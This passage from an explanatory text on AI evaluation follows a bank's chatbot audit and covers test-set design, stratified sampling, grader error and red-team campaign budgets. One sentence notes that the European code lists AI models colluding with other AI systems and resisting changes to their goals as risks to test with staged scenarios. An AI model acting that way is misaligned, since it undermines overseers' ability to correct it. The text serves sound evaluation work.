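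Under the city's rules, an auditor may use test data only when there are too few records of the tool's real use for a statistically significant audit, and the summary must then explain where the data came from. The auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In the California census data that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used, Native Americans make up 0.9 percent, so an auditor could omit their ratio. This rule avoids publishing ratios based on a handful of people, but a test set that matches the population can then produce no result for the smallest groups. The law does not require auditors to search for applications that the tool handles badly.

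NIST's guidance has no legal force. Its January 2026 draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, recommends starting with the purpose of the evaluation, choosing benchmarks that suit it, then running them and reporting the results. The draft is about automated benchmarks, so it isn't a guide to finding new attacks.

### What practitioners want from a robustness audit

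Vague rules leave auditors to work out the details. In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published a list of 44 requirements that any method of auditing robustness should meet. They took 43 from 74 studies, selected from 2,890 records, and asked 128 practitioners to rate each one. The last came from comments by two of those practitioners, so nobody rated it.

One of the requirements is the demand for varied and sufficient test data described earlier. Three others bear directly on a test set:

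- *Scope.* The audit should define the claim, the boundary of the system, the disturbances and failure modes it covers, the settings of use, its assumptions and the reasons for any exclusions.
- *Test conditions.* Auditors should use defined sources of stress, such as altered inputs, adversarial examples and shifts in the data, and should add a second method where one isn't enough.
- *Limits.* The report should give the evidence, its limitations, the remaining risks and the conditions for reproducing the results.

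The requirement on scope may be the most useful for the bank. Its corpus contains no messages in Welsh, so the bank would have to add some or explain in writing why it left them out. The requirement that the two practitioners suggested also applies, because the bank depends on a supplier's model. Auditors should identify such outside components, consider what happens if they fail or change, and explain how limited access to them weakens the audit's conclusion.

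The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2 percent of the 5,504 ratings, and 41 of the 43 requirements met the study's standard for strong support, which included agreement from at least 75 percent of respondents. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because only 143 of the 1,720 people invited replied. The team had found many of them by searching for projects on topics such as "AI robustness", so they probably favoured robustness audits already. It is also hard to disagree with a statement that data should "sufficiently" cover what is relevant, and two auditors who endorse it could still choose very different numbers of edge cases, such as 50 and 5,000.

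Agreement on the requirements doesn't show that they work. Owotogbe and colleagues say that nobody has yet evaluated them in real audits. Researchers could test them directly by giving two groups of auditors the same systems with planted flaws, having only one group follow the requirements, and counting the flaws each group finds.

### Whether a benchmark measures the right thing

A test can be large and well documented and still measure something other than what its name suggests. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. If the bank has a "fraud resistance" test in which every message asks the assistant to explain the bank's fraud policy, a perfect score shows that the assistant knows the policy, but the assistant may still read out a customer's balance to a fraudster.

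For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16 percent of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. About 27 percent relied on convenience sampling, using whatever cases were easy to get. One example is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle large, awkward ones.

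These findings matter for regulation because companies submit benchmark results as evidence. Seth and Sankarapu (May 2026) examine the gap between what rules require and what behavioural tests show. The European code, for example, lists a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems and harmful resistance to changes in its goals as possible sources of risk. A staged scenario can reveal either behaviour. But if the model behaves well in every scenario, the results are evidence about the underlying tendency only if the scenarios would have brought it out.

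### Errors in the auditor's own software

Some researchers check construct validity by editing a benchmark's questions. The score should stay about the same when only the format changes, but it should usually change when the edit alters the property being tested. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) applies this check to five safety benchmarks, using two small open-weight models, and records everything that went wrong in the researchers' own software.

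| Fault | Misleading result |
| --- | --- |
| New answer labels never reached the prompt that the scoring program used | The model looks steadier than it is |
| A program could read only 44 percent of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong | The model looks less accurate than it is |
| The scoring treated the stereotyped sentence in each pair as the right answer | A heavily biased model scores 99 percent |
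| Correct answers always came first in the list | A model scores 100 percent |
| The program searched the 50 likeliest words for two particular words, and usually found neither | Changes of format and wording seem to have no effect |

The team had a check for the first fault. It compared prompts before and after each edit, but it used the output of an older part of the software, where nearly all the edits worked. On two benchmarks, none of the label changes reached the newer scoring program. The team introduced the last fault in the table while repairing the first.

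In another case, the software worked but the result was ambiguous. One benchmark swaps the social groups mentioned in a question, and a fair model should give the same answer. One model's score was exactly the same after the swaps, which could mean either that it was fair or that it was guessing. It had answered only 34 percent of the questions correctly, with three options to choose from.

Li and colleagues then applied six checks to the ten combinations of model and benchmark. Three combinations were unsuitable for the method, three relied on unvalidated scoring, two failed a numerical check and two counted only as exploratory. None could be counted as confirmed, because two of the six checks were still only proposals. The two exploratory combinations passed every check that the team ran.

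The study covers one team's software, so it can't show how common such errors are, but it does show that several of them produce believable numbers. A regulator who received only the 99 percent score couldn't tell that it meant the opposite of fairness. Li and colleagues therefore want auditors to publish a log of each error, with its symptom, its fix and how much it changed the main result. The log would help a regulator judge how carefully the team had looked, although a short one could mean either that the software had few errors or that the search was superficial.

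### Disputes over what was tested

Even when test results are correct, people can disagree about which system they describe. Suppose that before an election, a non-profit tests several chatbots on questions about voting and reports that one of them gets a third of the answers wrong.

The chatbot's developer objects that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replies that it got comparable results on the chatbot's website.

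The answers are still wrong, and they matter because other companies build products on the developer interface, and those products' users may ask about voting too. But most readers would take the figure to mean that a voter who opens the chatbot's website gets a wrong answer a third of the time, and only results from the website can support that claim. The non-profit's reply would settle the matter if it included results from asking both versions the same questions at about the same time, since the right answer can change when a registration deadline passes.

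The European code tries to prevent this kind of dispute by defining "model" broadly. The term covers versions with few or no safeguards as well as versions in wide use, so a developer can't assess only the best-protected one. The bank also has to choose which version to test. If it tests the supplier's model through a developer interface, without the bank's own filters and account-lookup tools, the results describe the model and may make the assistant look better or worse than it is.

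### Private test questions

Auditors can describe the configuration in full without spoiling the test, but publishing the questions is riskier. Later models may train on them, and a high score may then partly reflect memorization, as it probably did for some models on the old set of school arithmetic problems. A government that wants to compare this year's models with next year's needs questions that neither has seen, which is a good reason to keep them private. One government evaluator does this with DualChem, a chemistry benchmark.

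If a test set is secret, outsiders can't look for ambiguous questions or wrong answers in the key. If a private benchmark had the same fault as Li and colleagues' reversed scoring, only the people running it could notice. A limited group of outside experts could still inspect the questions under a duty of confidentiality, which is already expected of independent evaluators under the European code.

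## How to assemble a test batch for an audit

The bank's clean pass on last year's conversations left its questions about attacks, new products and rare situations unresolved, because the corpus held few or no cases that could answer them. To avoid this, an auditor can start from the claims and work towards the cases:

1. Write down each claim and its pass mark.
2. Describe how people are expected to use the system.
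3. Divide that use into *strata*, groups of cases that don't overlap.
4. Draw cases at random within each stratum, and add others for conditions that past use can't test.
5. Fix the right answers and the grading rules.
6. Have people re-mark a sample of answers to measure the grader's errors.
7. Keep part of the batch private.

The auditor should finish the first five steps before running the assistant, because it is easy to find excuses for a failure after seeing it.

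### From claims to strata

The bank's earlier claim covered only English messages with up to three typing errors. Suppose it now wants to make three broader claims:

- The assistant fails in at most 0.5 percent of the conversations expected this year.
- It fails in at most 5 percent of conversations in each of six rare but sensitive groups.
- It resists fraudsters who know a customer's name and phone number but not the password.

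Last year's records show how common most kinds of conversation are, but someone has to decide which groups should have their own stratum. Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, recommend asking whom the system has to work for, then consulting people who know how those groups differ. They also reviewed 32 papers from a 2022 conference track on datasets and benchmarks, and found that only three had explicitly considered groups when building a dataset.

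A random sample from the web for testing a Portuguese hate speech detector would be mostly Brazilian, and it could miss words whose meaning depends on the country, such as "bicha", which is a queue in Portugal and a slur in Brazil. Groups with more varied language need more cases, so a small population can need more than a large one. Giving extra weight to a few cases doesn't help, because it has the same effect as repeating them.

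The bank's conversations about customers who have died involve executors, joint accounts and relatives who disagree. A hundred messages asking how to report a death would fill that stratum but leave those situations untested.

### Dividing the cases among strata

The classical rule for dividing a sample, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives each stratum cases in proportion to

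*N* × *S*,

where *N* is the stratum's size and *S* is the standard deviation of results within it. For a stratum with failure rate *p*, *S* is √[*p*(1 − *p*)]. Large strata therefore get more cases, and so do strata with more failures (up to a rate of one half).

The table shows 1,000 cases divided using the invented failure rates from earlier: 1 in 10,000 for routine requests, 1 in 1,000 for disputed payments and 1 in 20 for accounts of customers who have died. The true overall failure rate is 0.068 percent, and the last column gives the standard error of its estimate.

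| Division | Routine | Disputed | Died | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same shares as real use | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.081 points |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | 0.053 points |
| Neyman's rule | 642 | 203 | 155 | 0.044 points |

Allocating test cases in proportion to real use gives the least precise estimate here. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rarest group, which gets only ten cases.

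Neyman's rule requires the failure rates that the test is meant to find, so *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) treats it as an ideal that nobody can apply directly. An auditor can instead use rates from an earlier version of the system, or estimate them as results come in. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used another model's uncertainty as a substitute, which reduced the mean squared error by about 16 percent compared with plain random sampling. Equal or proportional division among the same strata reduced it by about 9 percent.

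Neyman's rule is also designed only for the overall estimate. A claim about a rare group needs enough cases from that group, whatever its share of traffic. To support a failure-rate limit of 5 percent, 59 cases without a failure are enough, and 100 cases allow one failure. The auditor can set these minimums first and then divide the remaining cases. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also includes a minimum per stratum in its allocation method.

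### Answers and grading rules

Two staff members should separately write the correct answer to each case, then settle any disagreements before the run. They should date the answers because fees change. The grading rules have to cover awkward outcomes, such as a correct explanation with the wrong phone number. If handing a customer over to a human counts as a success, the auditor needs a limit on needless handovers; otherwise an assistant that hands over every customer would pass.

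Even published answer keys contain mistakes. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for them by running 114 models on 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. A question's key is probably wrong if stronger models match it less often than weaker ones do. Of the 200 most suspicious questions on this measure, 95 percent had wrong keys, according to checks by language models.

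The bank has too few assistants to copy the method, but it can recheck cases that its better assistants fail. It should also recheck some passes, because if staff look for mistakes in the answer key only after a failure, every correction will favour the assistant.

### Checking the grader

The bank uses a language model to grade the answers, so people have to mark some of the same answers independently. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes a sensible way to do this. The sample had 15 answers from each of nine models, spread evenly across the grader's scores so that easy answers didn't crowd out borderline ones. Experts marked them without seeing the grader's verdict or the model's name. Because the sample contains many borderline answers, its agreement rate doesn't describe the whole test.

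This check is harder when the grader has marked every answer correct. If people re-mark 300 of those answers and find no failures, they have shown only that fewer than about 1 percent of all the answers marked correct are failures, and the bank hopes to establish a rate ten times lower. It therefore also needs known failures, which it can collect from older versions of the assistant and mix in with the other answers. If the grader catches 95 of 100 known failures, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 90 percent, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate for 3,000 clean cases from 0.10 to 0.11 percent. Real failures may be subtler than the collected ones, so this correction could still be too small.

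False alarms matter once the grader starts flagging answers. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark for both kinds of error by putting the limit into the earlier formula for the flagged rate. With a sensitivity of 90 percent, a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent and a limit of 0.5 percent, the adjusted pass mark is 0.95 percent. At that rate, over half of the flags would be false alarms. With so few flags, it is simpler to have people check them all.

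For common failures, such as successful attacks on a weak model, an auditor can instead correct the measured rate for the judge's errors. One example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* needed about 200 human-marked answers to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. That is precise enough to be useful for a failure rate of 30 percent, but the interval is far too wide for a rate of 0.5 percent.

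The bank also can't use the supplier's figures for the grader. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured graders by *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. A perfect grader scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. On biology questions, the same grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In one comparison, applying a correction with shared error rates to both models led to the wrong one being ranked as better with high confidence.

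The grader's accuracy may also vary between strata. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), dividing the human marking by stratum saves the most when the grader predicts human ratings well in some strata and poorly in others. If the bank's grader is reliable on card payments but poor on inheritance, most of the human marking should go to inheritance.

### Placing cases on a difficulty scale

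An auditor who runs several other systems on the batch can also estimate how hard each case is. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, puts cases and test-takers on one scale. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers a case correctly is

*P*(correct) = 1 / {1 + exp[−*a*(θ − *b*)]},

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the case's difficulty and *a* is its *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance. If *a* is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty has an 88 percent chance and a model one unit below it has a 12 percent chance. Land and Bikel use a longer version with a lower limit for lucky guesses and an upper limit for cases that even the strongest model gets "wrong", often because the key is at fault.

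Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty on this scale leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the numbers have no meaning by themselves. *BRIDGE* (2026) makes them interpretable by relating difficulty to the time people need for each task.

Difficulty estimated on older models may not hold for a new one. The formula assigns each case a single difficulty that applies to all models, but a new model may have gained an ability its predecessors lacked, or lost one they had. The estimates are also rough. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers usually have tens or hundreds of models, far fewer test-takers than a large human exam has, and that querying the same model repeatedly doesn't add test-takers.

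*RIDE* (2025) reports more stable results. It used 35 models to estimate the difficulty of 2,000 questions, and adding up to five more models barely changed the difficulty ranking. But the original 35 supplied at least seven eighths of the data, so this is weak evidence about whether the same questions are hard for a new model.

The problem is clearest when people use old results to shorten a test. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) predicted full benchmark scores from small sets of questions chosen using other models' results. The predictions tended to be too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using such sets on models far outside the range of the original ones. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025)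 tested 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks and concluded that the methods fail when people need them most, on new models of unknown ability.

The bank can still use difficulty to check that the batch isn't trivial, but it shouldn't remove easy cases from the random part, because easy conversations are part of real use.

### Edge cases and changed conditions

Most ideas for edge cases come from incident records and from the staff who take over when the assistant can't cope. The bank uses both to define its six rare strata:

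- accounts of customers who have died
- suspected victims of fraud
- powers of attorney
- customers in debt
- children's accounts
- transfers close to a limit or deadline

It then draws the cases at random from its records. Staff can also write extra cases, such as transfers just below, at and just above the daily maximum. These are good for finding faults, but they don't count towards the upper bound for the stratum.

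To create unfamiliar cases, the auditor should change one named condition at a time. A translator could put 100 of last year's English conversations into Welsh and change nothing else. If the originals pass and the translations fail, the cause is either the language or a bad translation, so a second Welsh speaker can check the translations. Difficulty ratings may also change in translation. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) selected questions by their difficulty in one language and used them to rank models in another. The rankings held up well for arithmetic (rank correlation of 0.95) but less well for general knowledge (0.88).

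The new savings account has no past conversations to edit, so the test cases have to be written from scratch. Language models can write them cheaply, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial evaluation, warns that they tend to repeat a few patterns and undersample rare situations. A model may also fail to test its own blind spots when it writes questions for itself or a related model. The chapter recommends comparing the generated cases with 20 to 50 human-written ones, and using them only if the two sets' difficulties correlate above 0.8.

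### Attacks: covering every type or concentrating on the hardest

Before anyone attacks the assistant, the auditor should write down the threat and the budget. The bank's attackers know a customer's name and phone number, have five accounts and get two days per campaign. Following the Stanford chapter, the auditor would also list the attack types and set a minimum number of cases for each, a target range of difficulty and the rules for counting an attack as successful.

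Its main example compares two ways to spend 50 hours of testing. Fifty testers could spend an hour each trying many types of attack, or five experts could spend ten hours each on one type. The first plan is better for finding an unguarded route. The second produces attacks strong enough to distinguish a fairly robust system from a very robust one, but could miss a simple attack of another type.

With 20 campaigns, the bank can't test every type of attack thoroughly. If it runs five campaigns on each of four types and they all fail, the upper bound on the success rate for each type is 45 percent. If it runs all 20 on one type and they all fail, the bound for that type is 14 percent, but the other three remain untested. A reasonable compromise is to scan every type quickly, then run full campaigns on the types that came closest to working. The report should give the results by type, not just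 an average.

### The bank's batch

The bank can afford 4,000 graded cases and 20 campaigns. It draws 3,000 conversations at random from last year's records, at most one per customer, and 100 from each rare stratum. The remaining 400 test four new conditions, with 100 cases each. If nothing fails, the usual formula gives these upper bounds:

| Part | Trials | Upper bound | Claim it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
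| Random conversations | 3,000 | 0.1% | Failures are at most this common in conversations like last year's |
| Each rare stratum | 100 | 3% | Failures are at most this common in that group |
| Each new condition | 100 | 3% | Failures are at most this common in cases produced the same way |
| Campaigns | 20 | 14% | Another campaign of the same kind succeeds at most this often |

Each bound holds with 95 percent confidence on its own. For the bounds on all six rare strata to hold together with 95 percent confidence, each must rise to about 4.7 percent, which is still within the claimed limit of 5 percent.

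The campaign bound assumes that the testers worked independently, without sharing notes. It also allows substantial risk. If each campaign had a 14 percent chance of success, there would be a better than even chance that at least one of five fraudsters with the same skills and budget succeeded.

### When 80 of the unfamiliar cases fail

Suppose that everything else passes but 80 of the 400 cases under new conditions fail. It is tempting to pool them with the random part:

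80 / (3,000 + 400) = 2.4 percent.

This figure doesn't describe any real population of messages, because the ratio of 3,000 ordinary messages to 400 unusual ones comes only from how the bank spent its budget. With 6,000 random cases, the same assistant would have scored about 1.25 percent.

The correct calculation weights each part's failure rate by its expected share of real use, as in the earlier example with three kinds of conversation. Suppose that 97 percent of this year's conversations will resemble last year's and the rest will divide as follows:

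| Condition | Failures in 100 | Expected share of use | Contribution to overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New savings account | 10 | 2.0% | 0.200% |
| Messages in Welsh | 55 | 0.4% | 0.220% |
| Messages dictated by voice | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025% |
| Account-lookup tool unavailable | 10 | 0.1% | 0.010% |

The random part had no failures, so it adds nothing to the estimate, which is about 0.46 percent. The rare strata don't need a separate term in the calculation, because conversations from those groups already appear in the random part in their natural proportions. Treating the 400 cases as one group would give 3 percent × 20 percent = 0.6 percent, which is too high because Welsh makes up a quarter of the cases but less than a seventh of the expected new traffic.

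An estimate of 0.46 percent is just within the bank's limit of 0.5 percent, but it doesn't account for chance. If a cautious auditor replaces each failure rate with its upper bound, including 0.1 percent for the random part, the total rises to about 0.75 percent. The main claim is therefore unresolved, but a claim that the assistant can handle Welsh would be plainly false.

The bank could send all Welsh messages to human staff. If that works every time, the cautious total drops to about 0.49 percent, just low enough for the claim to hold. But this result depends on the forecast shares. If an advertising campaign doubled the number of savings questions, the total would be well over the limit again.

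### Results that should stop a release

Before the run, the auditor should write down which results would stop the release. For the bank, one confirmed disclosure of another customer's data should be enough, whichever part of the batch it came from, because the harm is serious and an attacker can repeat a method that works.

For ordinary mistakes, a zero-failure rule would be too strict. The random part can have up to eight failures in 3,000 cases and still keep the upper bound below 0.5 percent. If the limit for a rare stratum is 5 percent, it can have one failure in 100 cases but not two, which would raise the upper bound to 6.2 percent.

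Even the rule for rare strata would usually reject an assistant that is well within the limit. If an assistant fails 1 percent of the time in every rare group, it has about an 84 percent chance of failing at least twice in one or more of the six strata, which breaks the rule. With 300 cases per stratum instead of 100, the bank could allow eight failures in each, and such an assistant would nearly always pass. If the bank can't test that many cases in all six, it can draw a fresh sample of 300 wherever the first 100 contained two or three failures. The plan has to include this option from the start, because a second chance makes it easier for a bad assistant to pass.

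A failure under a new condition doesn't have to block the whole release. The bank can release the assistant without Welsh support, provided it tests whether the assistant reliably recognises Welsh and hands those conversations over.

### How much of the budget attacks deserve

People who would spend more on attacks argue that additional random cases soon add little. Doubling the random part to 6,000 would lower the upper bound on the failure rate only from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, and a fraudster doesn't choose messages at random. The claim of 0.5 percent needs only 598 cases without a failure, so most of the 3,000 seem unnecessary. The best support for this view is Kaur's calculation, in which a single failed search by a very discriminating team is worth thousands of harmless benchmark answers.

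The opposing argument, from the software-testing dispute, is that a search for faults can't show how reliable a program is in use. Kaur's comparison also depends on success rates that laboratories rarely measure. And 598 cases are enough only if none fails. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 conversations, which is well within the limit, has a 55 percent chance of passing all 598. With 3,000 cases and up to eight failures allowed, its chance of passing is over 99 percent.

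For the bank, this second argument justifies about 3,000 random cases but not many more. Any extra money would be better spent on positive controls, in which the same testers attack a copy of the assistant that has a planted leak.

### What to report

Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures from leading developers and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the disclosures described how strongly the trials depended on each other. Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields to complete for each category of harm. The table shows the essential fields for two parts of the bank's batch, assuming no failures.

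| Field | Random part | Campaigns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm and threat | Wrong answers to ordinary customers | Disclosure of data to a fraudster with a name and phone number |
| Procedure | Fixed sample, one answer per case | Adaptive, two days each |
| Unit of trial | Conversation | Campaign |
| Trials and failures | 3,000 and 0 | 20 and 0 |
| Dependence between trials | One conversation per customer | Separate testers, no shared notes |
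| Upper bound | 0.1% | 14% |
| Success rate on flawed and acceptable systems | Assumed rates, stated in advance | Measured on copies with and without a planted leak |
| Coverage of real use | Lacks 3% of expected traffic | Four types of attack, results by type |
| Claim supported | At most 0.1% failures in conversations like last year's | At most 14% success for campaigns of this kind |

The template has no field for the grader's error rates, so the bank should add one and also record the exact version of the assistant, its instructions and its tools.

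### Retesting and replacing cases

If only the mix of inputs changes, the bank can reweight its existing results instead of rerunning the batch, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a chapter of the same textbook, explains. For example, if savings questions become more common, the auditor can put the new share into the calculation above. But reweighting can't correct for a change in how the system answers, whether from further training or new instructions, or for a change in the right answers. The bank therefore needs a new run if it introduces a new model, filter, tool or overdraft fee. It also needs one if it receives a kind of message that the batch doesn't contain.

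Retesting also uses up cases, for the reason Hamlet and Taylor gave about old debugging tests. The auditor should therefore give the supplier a random half of the cases in any failing group and keep the rest private. If the new version passes the 50 Welsh cases the supplier received but still fails 25 of the hidden ones, the supplier has fixed the examples it saw without fixing most of the problem. The auditor can then use both halves to check that old faults don't return, and draw new cases for the next estimate.

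The bank's own developers shouldn't have access to the private half either. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep such collections under controlled access. Attacks need replacing sooner than other cases because developers train models to resist the known ones. Each major release therefore needs new attack campaigns by people who are free to try other methods.
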